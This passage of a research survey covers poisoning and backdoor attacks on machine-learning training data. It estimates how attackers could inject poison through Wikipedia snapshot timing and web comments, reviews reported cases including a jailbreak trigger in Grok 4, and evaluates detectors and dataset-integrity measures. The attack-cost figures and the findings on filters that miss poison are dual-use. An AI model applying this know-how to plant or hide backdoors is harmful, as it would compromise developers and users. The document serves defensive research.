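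The attacker therefore has to predict when the software will reach a given article. Carlini and colleagues found that the software worked through the articles in a regular order and at a steady pace, so they could usually predict the time to within about half an hour. They call an attack that relies on such predictions frontrunning. They used 18 months of Wikipedia's edit history, rather than edits of their own, to estimate how quickly volunteers undo changes, and found that about 32% of reversions took more than an hour. Combining the two measurements, they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles.

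The 6.5% figure is an average success rate, so a single well-timed edit to one article would get into the snapshot about one time in 15. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned articles in one snapshot would need about 3,800 malicious edits in roughly a day, and Wikipedia would probably block the attacker long before then. Carlini and colleagues made cautious assumptions about timing, but they say that editing limits and bans would probably keep anyone from reaching 6.5%. The estimate is more worrying when an attacker needs only a few articles and can try again at the next snapshot.

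Wikipedias in other languages were often easier to poison. Among 35 of them, the estimated poisoning rate ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, which makes the timing more predictable. Datasets in those languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

Wikipedia's share of the training data for English models has shrunk. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential 2018 language model. In Dolma 3, the corpus behind the recent OLMo models, it accounts for 0.067% of documents, according to Graf and colleagues. Even if an attacker poisoned 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles, the poisoned articles would make up only about 0.004% of such a corpus. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that even a share this small could matter.

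### What maintainers have changed

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the problem. Six datasets, including CC-3M and the LAION collections, now come with a cryptographic hash of each picture, so developers can detect a swapped one. The researchers also added an option to check these hashes to the download tool that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged.

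The protection works only if developers turn it on, and it makes them discard pictures that have changed for harmless reasons, so LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional. Three datasets published in 2023, after the paper first appeared, had no hashes. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness there, but Carlini and colleagues record no change to the snapshot process.

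Maintainers still publish datasets as lists of links. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes DataComp CommonPool, a collection of links to 12.8 billion pictures with text. It includes a hash of each picture, but users still have to fetch the pictures from the live web. In August 2024, LAION's *Releasing Re-LAION-5B* announced a revised version of its largest collection, again as links. The revision removed links to suspected child abuse material and was not a response to poisoning.

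The prices and percentages from 2022 and 2023 are therefore historical. Other people may have bought the domains since, and more domains will have expired. The weakness remains wherever a developer downloads pictures from old links without checking them.

### From a web comment to a training corpus

Most text for language models comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that stores the pages themselves, so buying an expired domain can't change a page already in the archive. An attacker could put text on his own website before the next crawl, but he wouldn't know whether the crawler would visit the site or whether developers would keep the text.

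Graf and colleagues studied a broader route in July 2026. Many websites let visitors post comments, so an attacker can add text to pages he doesn't own. To estimate how often such text would reach a training corpus, they multiplied three probabilities:

P(included) = P(the page has comments) × P(the comment survives extraction) × P(the page survives filtering)

The researchers checked 181,857 pages in a recent Common Crawl archive and found that 3.4% had comments. In copies of those pages, they replaced real comments with poisoned ones, then ran software that strips out menus, code and other clutter. The software kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments.

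The third probability comes from the filters used to build Dolma 3. Simple rules about features such as length and repetition kept 28.8% of the remaining pages. A language filter kept 40.4% of those, mostly by discarding pages that weren't in English, and a quality filter kept 47.1% of the rest. Together the filters kept about 5.5%. The result is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned pages for their gibberish backdoor. At a success rate of 0.0013, an attacker would have to try to poison about 250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages to get that many into the corpus.

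Graf and colleagues simulated the injection because posting comments on real websites could have harmed the sites and their users. They also set up private copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform in their data, and confirmed that posted comments appeared in the text that a crawler would collect.

The calculation treats each of the 190,000 attempts as a page drawn at random from the crawl. Since 96.6% of such pages have no comments, only about 6,400 of the attempts would land on a page that has any. An attacker who could recognise those pages would therefore need far fewer than 190,000 attempts.

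Other assumptions make the attack look easier than it is. A page can have comments without accepting new ones from strangers. In a larger sample of 372,883 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429, or 23%, had a form that required no account. If the attacker can use only those, the number of pages he has to try rises to more than 800,000. The estimate also leaves out the chance that a spam filter or moderator deletes a comment before the crawler arrives. Because the pages came from a finished crawl, the calculation also assumes that the attacker picks pages the next crawl will visit.

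Surviving comments are also much shorter than the poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, while the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. 250 such comments would contain about 12,500 tokens, 3% of the amount in the original attack. Matching the full amount would take about 8,400 surviving comments and more than six million attempts. The experiments do not show whether the number of documents or the number of tokens would matter more for such short texts, so the estimate of 190,000 attempts may be too low.

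The filters offered little protection against the poison. Pages with ordinary comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with poisoned ones. The filters evaluate whole pages, so a comment on a good page usually survives with it. Graf and colleagues also had a language model repeatedly rewrite comments using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival, probably for the same reason.

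Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them, which could make more difference. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had passed all the filters. Claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3% of the rewritten pages, but gibberish linked to a trigger survived in only 1.2%. In examples of a model complying with harmful requests, the harmful content survived 70.0% of the time and the trigger 6.7%. When Graf and colleagues tried other triggers, survival rates were similar or lower. The 250-document result wouldn't apply to a corpus rewritten this way, because it concerns the kind of poison that rewriting removes.

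The same method ruled out ads bought through advertising networks, which let anyone place ads on thousands of websites. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million ad slots in Common Crawl and found no text ads. Almost 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the ads load only when a browser runs the page's code. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a browser, most of the ads appeared, but in separate frames that text extraction doesn't read. About 5.6% of slots contained readable text, all of it automatic suggestions from Google or stray code, and none written by an advertiser. The study didn't cover sponsored articles or other advertising that a publisher approves, so those remain possible routes.

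### Reported cases

Some people have tried to alter training data outside the laboratory. Their attempts differ in how the material was meant to influence a system and in how much has been confirmed. A chatbot that searches the web while answering can repeat a planted claim without having trained on it, and the claim disappears from its answers once the search stops returning the page containing it. Confirming a backdoor would require evidence that the poisoned samples were in the training set, that the trigger works, and that the samples caused the behaviour.

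| Case | Intended route | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Spam reported as legitimate mail | Training, no trigger | Attempt |
| Altered ransomware files | Training, no trigger | Possible attempt |
| Public jailbreak prompts | Training, perhaps with a trigger | Unconfirmed claim |
| Pravda network | Training or web search | Retrieval at answer time |
| Nightshade images | Training, no hidden trigger | Attempt, with an effect in laboratory tests |
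| Poison Fountain and crawler traps | Training, no trigger | Altered data in public archives |

Spam filters are an obvious target because they learn from their users. In 2018 Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, described at least four large attempts over the previous winter to skew Gmail's filter, in which spammers reported large amounts of spam as legitimate mail. His account is first-hand, but the attacks he describes relied on mislabelling rather than a hidden trigger.

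The malware case is less clear. Researchers at McAfee noticed a sudden rise in reports of one ransomware family and traced it to many altered copies of the same file on a virus-sharing platform. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists the incident as a poisoning case. Some of the copies could not run, but security tools still classified them as ransomware. A detector trained on them might learn to flag harmless files. The incident was plausibly a poisoning attempt, but the misclassified files don't prove that any detector was damaged.

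The claim closest to a backdoor concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. In 2025 the security company Lakera wrote that a short tag containing the name of a well-known jailbreak author could remove the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4. Lakera suggested that jailbreak prompts posted on X had entered the training data. If so, the tag would work much like a trigger, although the people who posted the prompts may not have intended this. But without the training data, an outsider can't tell whether the model learned the link from those posts, found them through a search, or was just easy to jailbreak.

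The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site about US government contracting, a study of the network in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* described a coordinated attempt to make AI models repeat Russian disinformation. Researchers at the Atlantic Council later found that popular chatbots cited websites connected to the network. A citation suggests the chatbot found the page while answering, so this is better evidence of retrieval than of poisoned training. The articles may also have entered training data, but the citations can't establish that.

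The activist campaigns of 2026 provide the best evidence that altered material has entered real datasets. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* says they generally aim to feed future models enough bad material to make them less useful, but it reports no measured effect on a commercial model. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched 931,640 Reddit posts for discussions of ways to resist AI and found 3,312, of which 151 involved data poisoning. Most of those 151 were about a service called Poison Fountain or about poisoning training data in general.

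Poison Fountain gives crawlers text and code that look normal but contain deliberate mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of its code samples. Yet 93.6% of the samples passed the filters used for StarCoder2, an open code model, compared with 95.0% of real code. The filters check the code's form but not its correctness.

Crawler traps keep a crawler busy with an endless maze of generated pages. In one study, only 16.4% of this text passed the filters tested at first, but a trivial formatting change raised the figure to 91.9%. A low pass rate may therefore reflect only how the text happened to be formatted.

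Some of this material reached public archives. Zhang and colleagues found 564 documents in Common Crawl that came from three addresses that Reddit users had disclosed. One page from a crawler trap called Nepenthes was also in FineWeb, a pretraining dataset. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents all trained a model to give the same response to the same trigger, whereas the 564 contain unrelated mistakes or meaningless text, so the two counts aren't comparable. Finding the documents in an archive also doesn't show that any model learned from them.

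Nightshade, a more precise tool for artists, makes small changes to pictures so that an image generator trained on them learns the wrong association with a word. Users downloaded it 250,000 times within five days of its release. Zhang and colleagues cite laboratory work in which fewer than 100 altered pictures corrupted one prompt in the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. Other studies they cite found that simple processing, such as enlarging the pictures, weakens this kind of protection. The affected word could loosely count as a trigger, but any user might type it, so a developer's own tests could reveal the problem.

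### Why the lack of confirmed backdoors proves little

None of these cases is a confirmed training-only backdoor in a deployed model. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset when they wrote their paper. In *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, a talk on the same work, Carlini (2023) contrasted about 6,000 papers on attacks against machine learning with "almost no 'real' attacks".

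Researchers looked for real attacks in two datasets by searching for domains that had changed hands since the dataset's release and now served different pictures. They found one such domain in CC-3M, and its new owner was using it to show advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, although about 183 million of its 408 million pictures had changed in some way by August 2022. The researchers could examine only a few thousand domains by hand, and they would have missed any attack that used another route or another dataset.

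Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models, because the developers don't publish it. The developers have the data but may not know what to look for, since a working backdoor leaves test scores almost unchanged. The attacker has no reason to tell anyone and may not have used the trigger yet. If a backdoored agent ran a harmful command, its owner might blame an ordinary error or a malicious web page that the agent had just read.

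Successful backdoors are probably rare. An attacker who poisons web text has to wait for a new model, can't be sure that the samples were included in its training data, and may find that post-training removes their effect. Planting a page for a chatbot to find in a search is a faster way to influence it. Activists would also have a strong reason to publicise a success, but the evidence from their campaigns so far shows only that altered data reached datasets, not that it affected a model.

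The less likely backdoors are to come to light, the weaker the lack of reports is as evidence against them. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten would eventually become public. Someone who put the chance of a backdoor in a particular model at 20% should then lower it to about 18% if no report appears. But if 20 deployed models had independent backdoors, there would be only about a 12% chance that none had become public. Nobody has a good way to measure the real rate. If it is low, the lack of reports is some evidence against widespread backdoors but hardly any against a single well-hidden one.

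## Finding poisoned samples by inspecting the dataset

Developers can search their own training data for poisoned samples, even when outsiders can't, but they need a rule that separates poisoned samples from clean ones. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argued in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no such rule can work without an assumption about the data or the attack.

### Why a trigger can look like any other feature

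Suppose a training set contains some photographs of cats in hats, all labelled "cat", and hats are rare in the other classes. A network may learn that a hat is a sign of a cat, and anyone could then add a hat to a photograph of a dog and get the answer "cat". An attacker may have pasted the hats in, or owners may have dressed up their cats. The dataset could be identical in both cases, so no program that sees only the dataset can tell which happened.

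Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels alone. The resulting models were more likely to answer "cat" when a picture contained a hat. Models can also learn such shortcuts without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model trained on the unaltered ImageNet answer "tennis ball", and an earlier study they cite found that deer antlers have a similar effect on models trained on CIFAR-10.

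Many detectors borrow from robust statistics, which finds tampered data by assuming that clean data follow a known distribution, such as a bell curve. Nobody has such a description for photographs, so each detector has to assume something else and can fail where that assumption is false. Manoj and Blum's filtering theorem assumes that the possible triggers are already listed. Other methods assume that the trigger is small, so they can miss a larger one, such as a hat.

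### Treating the backdoor as the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues proposed to assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure strength by how much one more example helps. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with a certain feature when exactly k of its training samples have that feature. "Output" here means how strongly the model favours the example's label over the others. The strength of the feature at k is

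s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

A working backdoor must be strong at some k, because g has to rise somewhere between 0 and p. A model trained without poisoned samples rarely gives triggered images the attacker's label, so g(0) is low, while a model trained on all p of them usually does, so g(p) is high. If a natural feature were stronger than the backdoor, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to flag the attacker's trigger first.

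To find the strongest feature without knowing what it is, they trained 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. From these they estimated, for every pair of images, how much training on one raises the output on the other. Poisoned images raise one another's output strongly because they all contain the same trigger. A search algorithm then looks for groups of images with the largest mutual effect, scores each image by how often it appears in such a group, and deletes the highest-scoring 10%.

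Khaddaj and colleagues tested the defence against eight attacks, half of them clean-label, with poison fractions from 1.5% to 10%. After the deletion, they retrained the network and measured its accuracy on test images that all carried the trigger. For one dirty-label attack at 1.5%, the defence raised this accuracy from 19.9% to 85.1%. With the defence, accuracy on triggered images was at least 83% for all eight attacks. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points, which is unsurprising because deleting 5,000 images to remove 750 poisoned ones also removes at least 4,250 clean ones.

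Another method in the same comparison assumes that poisoned samples don't help the model with clean ones. It did slightly better on six of the eight attacks but reached only 71.3% on a clean-label attack at 10%. The assumption fails for that attack because correctly labelled pictures of birds do help a model recognise birds.

The strongest-feature assumption also failed once. With 5% dirty-label poison, a random half of the dataset contained enough poisoned images to teach the trigger completely, so adding another made no difference and the trigger's measured strength was about zero. Training on 30% of the data instead of half fixed this. But Khaddaj and colleagues could see the failure because they knew which images were poisoned, and a developer wouldn't know that. Few developers could train 100,000 copies of a large network either, and the method deletes a tenth of the data even if none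 of it is poisoned.

### Label audits

A label audit assumes that poisoned samples have wrong labels. It needs no trained network, only people who can recognise the right label.

In the example with 50,000 photographs, 500 of the 5,500 labelled "ship" show something else. A reviewer who checked 50 photographs from each class, 500 in all, would find four or five of the mislabelled ones on average and would miss all of them less than 1% of the time. Several dogs and frogs labelled "ship" would be hard to explain as ordinary mistakes.

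Smaller attacks are much harder to catch this way. If the attacker had poisoned only 20 images, as Yang, Chen and colleagues did in their CIFAR-10 experiments, the same audit would have less than a one-in-five chance of finding any of them. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to check about 7,000 images, or 700 per class. Even checking all 50,000 labels would not reveal clean-label poisoning, because the poisoned images are labeled correctly.

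### Activation clustering and spectral signatures

Two detectors from 2018 work only if poisoned and clean samples of the same class look different inside the network. The developer trains a network on the suspect data, runs every image with a given label, such as "ship", through it, and records the output of one of its later layers. She needs the full training set and access to the network's internals, but no samples known to be clean.

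Activation clustering, which Bryant Chen and other researchers proposed, divides these images into two groups. If the network recognises real ships by their shape and poisoned images by the trigger, the two should form separate clusters. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, tested a version that compresses the numbers for each image to ten and then applies k-means, a standard algorithm that sorts points around two centres. K-means always returns two groups, even for a clean class, so this version flags the smaller group only if it makes up at most 35% of the class.

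Spectral signatures, from Tran, Li and Mądry, gives each image a score. The recorded numbers form a matrix A, with one row for each of the n images in the class and one column for each of the d numbers. Subtracting the average row from every row gives the centred matrix Ã. Its top right singular vector, v, is the direction in which the rows are most spread out. The outlier score of image i is the square of its position along that direction:

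sᵢ = (ãᵢ · v)²,

where ãᵢ is the image's row in Ã. The images with the highest scores are the most suspicious.

In a simple case, this should work when the poisoned images lie far enough from the clean ones. Let ε now be the poisoned share of one class, and let D be the distance between the centre of the clean images and the centre of the poisoned ones. The gap between the centres adds ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance along the line joining them. If this is larger than the natural variation, v points roughly along that line. After centring, the clean images lie about εD from zero along v and the poisoned ones about (1 − ε)D on the other side, so their scores are roughly ε²D² and (1 − ε)²D². In the ship class, ε is 1/11, so a typical poisoned image scores about 100 times as high as a clean one.

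The same formulas predict failure when the poisoned share is very small or very large. With 20 poisoned images in the ship class instead of 500, D would need to be about 4.6 times as large to add the same variance. If half the class is poisoned, the poisoned and clean images get the same score.

Tamang encountered a half-poisoned class when he tested both detectors against a visible patch on CIFAR-10 and on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays with or without pneumonia. He repeated each experiment five times. The last column of the table gives the AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one (0.5 for guessing).

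| Dataset | Poison fraction | Attack success rate | Poisoned images found by clustering | AUROC of spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 98.9% | 99.6% | 0.986 |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.940 |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 100% | 99.5% | 0.894 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 96.5% | 96.0% | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 97.2% | 0.0% | 0.545 |

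At a 10% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, the attacker had moved 5,000 images into a class of 5,000. Neither cluster fell under the 35% limit, so clustering flagged nothing, and the spectral scores were almost useless. Tamang's combined score averages the two methods, so it could not help either. A developer who counted the images in each class would have noticed that one class had doubled in size.

The smaller declines in AUROC are partly an artefact of Tamang ranking the scores within each class before pooling them. When poisoned images make up a third of a class, they can't all rank in its top few per cent. At a 5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, even perfect scores would have given an AUROC of only about 0.85, so 0.811 is close to the maximum.

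On unpoisoned X-rays, clustering raised no false alarms. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, it raised none in three runs but flagged more than 1,700 clean images in one run and about 1,500 in another. Tamang has not explained the difference.

### How the 2018 methods compare with newer ones

Other papers report much worse results for both methods on CIFAR-10. In Khaddaj and colleagues' comparison, the dirty-label attack with 1.5% of the training data poisoned cut accuracy on triggered images to 19.9%. Accuracy was still 19.7% after activation clustering and 31.0% after spectral signatures. Spectral signatures worked far better against two of the clean-label attacks, restoring accuracy to more than 85%.

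Part of the disagreement may come from what the papers measure. A backdoor can still work after a detector finds most of the poisoned images. A detector that finds 90% of 750 poisoned images misses 75, which was enough for Turner and colleagues' dirty-label backdoor on this dataset.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, compared 12 existing detectors with their own on ten attacks, each of which succeeded more than 90% of the time. They focused on datasets whose classes differ in size, as most real ones do. The largest class of a reduced CIFAR-10 was twice the size of each of the other nine in the milder setting and 100 times the size in the severe one.

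Two of the newer methods in this comparison rely on different assumptions. Confusion training adds clean samples with deliberately wrong labels to make ordinary patterns hard to learn. It relies on the network still learning the backdoor. RPP relies on a trigger continuing to work when the image gets noisier. It adds random noise to each image many times and records the largest change in any class's predicted probability. This change should be smaller for poisoned images than for clean ones, and a set of 100 trusted images determines how small a change counts as suspicious.

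Each cell in the table gives the detection rate (the share of poisoned samples flagged), then the false-alarm rate (the share of clean samples flagged), both averaged over the ten attacks.

| Detector | Largest class 2 times the others | Largest class 100 times the others |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 43% / 6% | 24% / 8% |
| Activation clustering | 37% / 18% | 15% / 2% |
| Confusion training | 75% / 13% | 4% / 6% |
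| RPP | 91% / 11% | 71% / 13% |

Even in the milder setting, the methods from 2018 missed more than half of the poisoned samples. Lin and colleagues attribute the further decline to the methods' use of class-wide statistics, which large classes dominate and small classes make unreliable. Another possible reason, based on the variance formula, is that a few poisoned images in a very large class add little to its spread. RPP avoids class statistics and its performance declines less, but it flags more than one in ten clean images.

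Lin and colleagues ran the older detectors with their recommended settings and did not tune them for unequal classes, so a careful user might get somewhat better results. Attacks designed against a known detector can also make it less effective, so results on standard attacks are optimistic for any detector.

### Comparison with trusted samples

If the developer has some samples she knows are clean, she can compare the suspect ones with them. The detector in *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 trusted images per class, or 300 for CIFAR-10. The developer in the running example has more than that in her test set, and she can trust those images provided the attacker had no access to their source.

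SCR, short for Semantic Counterfactual Residualization, also begins with a network trained on the suspect data. For each image labelled "ship", it mixes the internal representations of the trusted ships, in whatever proportions come closest to the image's own representation. It then subtracts the mixture. In symbols, the remainder is

rᵢ = hᵢ − Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ,

where hᵢ represents the suspect image, the hⱼ represent the trusted ships, and the weights αᵢⱼ are never negative and add up to 1. The subtraction should remove most of what makes one ordinary ship different from another.

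A large remainder may simply come from an unusual ship, so SCR checks whether many remainders in one class point the same way, as they should if they come from the same trigger. It estimates this shared shift for each class and picks out any class whose shift is far larger than usual. Within that class, it flags images whose remainders lie far along the shared direction, using a cut-off based on the trusted images.

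The evaluation compared SCR with eight other detectors on up to 12 attacks per dataset, both dirty-label and clean-label. The table shows average detection and false-alarm rates for SCR and two of the others. SPECTRE, a refinement of spectral signatures, had the unrealistic advantage of knowing the target class and the number of poisoned samples. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Attacks | SCR | Confusion training | SPECTRE |
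|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 99.7% / 2.0% | 80.3% / 2.8% | 86.0% / 3.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9 | 99.9% / 0.4% | 62.0% / 1.3% | 65.6% / 0.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 9 | 99.8% / 0.2% | 87.0% / 1.2% | 66.1% / 0.3% |

SCR found at least 98% of the poisoned samples in every attack and flagged nothing in the three unpoisoned datasets. After Yang, Huang and colleagues deleted the flagged images and retrained, the average attack success rate was below 1% on each dataset, and clean accuracy was within 0.4 points of that of a model trained on clean data. Deleting the same number of images at random from each class left success rates of about 60% to 94%.

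These are the best figures in any comparison, but they come from the method's own inventors and depend heavily on the step that picks out a suspicious class. When the researchers removed this step, false alarms rose to between 47% and 63%. The step assumes that the attacker has a single target class. If the attacker had many, as in Gu and colleagues' attack that turned each digit into the next, every class might shift and none would stand out. Yang, Huang and colleagues leave attacks with several targets to future work. Their main comparison also used at least 500 poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and at least 50 on CIFAR-100, so it doesn't show how SCR would handle an attack with 20.

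### Filtering web-scale text

A pretraining corpus has no classes to compare and is far too large for people to read, so developers run filters that take little compute over every document, mostly to improve quality. Whether these filters also remove poison depends on what the poison looks like.

Quality filters can catch text that is obviously strange. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), an experiment on planting a harmless secret response during pretraining, a standard quality classifier marked all the poisoned texts as low quality, but the experiment made no attempt to disguise them. Such filters did little against the poisoned web comments. Graf and colleagues also added a filter that removes duplicate documents, and it made no difference. That filter compares whole documents, so pages with different main text would count as different even if their comments were alike.

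Perplexity filters flag text that a language model predicts poorly, on the assumption that poisoned text reads oddly. Wu and colleagues tested this on their fine-tuning data with GPT-2, a small older model. When limited to flagging at most 5% of clean examples, the filter caught 2.8% of the poisoned general-knowledge questions and none of the poison in the other two tasks. The poison was more predictable than the clean text, with a median perplexity of 59, against 233 for clean tweets.

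A related filter removes the examples with the highest loss during training, on the assumption that the model learns ordinary examples sooner than poisoned ones. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), discarding the highest-loss half of 10,000 training examples removed 48% of the poisoned ones, about the same as deleting half at random. Wu and colleagues found that their poisoned examples had lower losses than the clean ones, so using high loss to detect them gave AUROC values between 0 and 0.03.

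An AUROC near zero means almost every poisoned example ranked below almost every clean one. A filter that flagged examples with low losses would have caught nearly all the poisoned ones, and Wu and colleagues suggest trying this. But they compared equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples. A real dataset contains far more clean examples, many of them easy enough to have low losses too, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which end of the ranking to delete.

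Rewriting the data with a language model removes whatever the model treats as noise, without identifying the poison. The table combines Graf and colleagues' test on web pages with Wu and colleagues' test on exam questions.

| Poison | Study | Share that survived rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Graf and colleagues | 1.2% |
| Repetition of the user's words after a trigger | Graf and colleagues | 1.0% |
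| Trigger string for harmful answers | Graf and colleagues | 6.7% |
| Claim that one brand is better | Graf and colleagues | 65.3% |
| Rare words as a trigger | Wu and colleagues | 0% |
| A topic as a trigger | Wu and colleagues | 99.6–100% |

Wu and colleagues rewrote the questions with three different language models and got nearly identical results. When they trained on the rewritten questions, the backdoor triggered by a topic still worked more than 99% of the time. Rewriting therefore removes triggers that add nothing to a text's meaning but mostly keeps those that are part of it. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents, which were ordinary prose, might also survive, although neither study tested rewriting on them.

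More elaborate filters have the same weakness. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that filters which caught every example with a conspicuous trigger flagged less than 6% of the examples from a subtler attack, even when they had a full description of it.

### 250 poisoned documents among 260 million

Suppose, optimistically, that a developer has a much better filter, which flags 90% of poisoned documents and 0.1% of clean ones and judges each document independently. Suppose also that the corpus has 260 million documents, 250 of them poisoned.

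It then removes 225 poisoned documents and about 260,000 clean ones, and leaves 25 poisoned documents in the corpus. Only about one flagged document in 1,160 is poisoned, because clean documents outnumber poisoned ones by a million to one. Checking every flagged document by hand, at a minute each, would take more than 4,300 hours. If the developer has an earlier version of the corpus, comparing the two could leave far fewer documents to check.

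She could skip the checking and delete everything the filter flags. That would remove 0.1% of the corpus, which matters little unless the false alarms are concentrated in one subject or dialect. At the 2% false-alarm rate that SCR averaged on CIFAR-10, she would lose 5.2 million documents, which is still tolerable for pretraining.

Deleting 225 documents could stop the attack even though 25 remain. Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor failed with 100 documents, and a filter that caught only 60% would have left the attacker with that many. He would need to get 2,500 documents into the corpus for 250 to get past a filter that catches 90%. At the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for web comments, he would have to try about 1.9 million pages instead of 190,000.

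The assumption of independent judgements matters a great deal here because documents from one attacker tend to resemble one another, so a filter may catch nearly all of them or nearly none. In Yang, Huang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, confusion training found all the poisoned images in four of the attacks and none in two others. If "90%" means that the filter removes every poisoned document in nine attacks out of ten and none in the tenth, all 250 documents from the tenth remain and the backdoor works.

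The threshold of more than 100 documents is also specific to one behaviour, one trigger and one kind of training. For Hu and colleagues' agents, 250 documents were too few, while Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor needed as few as 20 samples in fine-tuning. Twenty-five leftover images would be more than the 20 that Yang, Chen and colleagues used to backdoor CIFAR-10 models.

For some attacks, the share of poisoned examples may matter rather than their number. Draganov and colleagues planted a preference without a trigger and found that success depended on this share: 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. If 25 poisoned examples from such an attack remained after inspection, they would probably be harmless among 260 million documents but could matter in a fine-tuning set of a few hundred.

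## Monitoring changes to a dataset

A detector that inspects one version of a dataset has to find the poisoned records among all the clean ones. A developer who kept a trustworthy record of the previous version can focus on what has changed since. But she must have started that record before the attack, and someone still has to judge whether the changes are harmful.

### What to record

Suppose a company trains a model to sort customers' messages into ten topics. Its dataset contains one million messages, each labeled with a topic, and new ones arrive every week.

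The company first needs a dataset manifest for each version, listing a cryptographic hash and a source for every record. The hash should cover the message and its label together, because otherwise an attacker could relabel messages without changing any hash. The source might be the help desk's export on a certain date, or the account that submitted the message.

Anyone who can alter the records may also be able to alter the manifest, so the person who approves a version signs its manifest digitally. She computes the signature from the manifest and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only someone with the secret key can make a valid one for an altered manifest.

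The company also has to know who made each change. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI and their partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends that whoever revises data should sign the revision. A signature only identifies a key, so someone who steals a contributor's key can sign changes too. The guidance also recommends an append-only ledger, a log in which people can add entries but not remove them. A simple way to build one is to include the hash of each manifest in the next manifest. If somebody rewrites an old manifest, its hash will no longer match the one recorded in the next.

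A program can compare the manifests of two versions and list what changed. Records listed only in the new manifest were added, those listed only in the old one were deleted, and those with the same record number but a different hash were altered.

Finally, the company has to make sure that it trains on the version it approved. Just before training, the server can hash the files it is about to read and compare the results with the signed manifest. Checking a day earlier would give an intruder time to alter the files before training. If the check fails, the guidance advises stopping the run and auditing the whole database.

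All of this establishes only that the data are the same as before. A message that arrived poisoned will pass every check.

### How a hash tree locates an altered record

SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32-byte hashes, so a manifest for a million records contains 32 megabytes of hashes. A hash tree, also known as a Merkle tree, condenses them into a single hash. The program joins the hashes of records 1 and 2 and hashes the result, then does the same for records 3 and 4, and so on. It repeats this process on the new hashes until only one, the root, is left. Altering a record changes its own hash and every hash above it, including the root, so the developer only has to sign the root.

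Suppose someone has altered the sixth of eight records. The root no longer matches the approved one. The hash for records 1 to 4 still matches, so the change is among records 5 to 8. The hash for records 5 and 6 doesn't match, so the change is in one of those two. Record 5's own hash matches, which leaves record 6. Finding it took three comparisons after the root. Each extra level of the tree adds one comparison and doubles the number of records it can hold, so a million records require 20 comparisons.

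The developer still has to hash every stored record to notice the change. The tree reduces data transfer when the two copies are in different places, since a supplier and a developer can find the altered record by exchanging less than a kilobyte of hashes instead of 32 megabytes. New records should go at the end of the list, because inserting one at the beginning would shift all the others and change almost every hash above them.

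### 250 poisoned messages in an update of 5,000

One week, the company's dataset gains 5,000 messages, of which 250 are poisoned. Each poisoned message contains a trigger phrase and has the label the attacker wants the model to give.

The poisoned messages are 0.025% of the whole dataset but 5% of the update. A reviewer who read 100 random messages from the whole dataset would have about a 2.5% chance of seeing a poisoned one. If she read 100 random messages from the update instead, she would see five poisoned ones on average and have less than a 1% chance of seeing none.

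Checking only the update also makes automatic detectors more useful. Suppose a filter flags 90% of poisoned messages and 0.1% of clean ones. Run on the whole dataset, it would flag 225 poisoned messages and about 1,000 clean ones. If it were run on just the update, it would flag the same 225 but only about five clean ones, so a person could easily check every flagged message.

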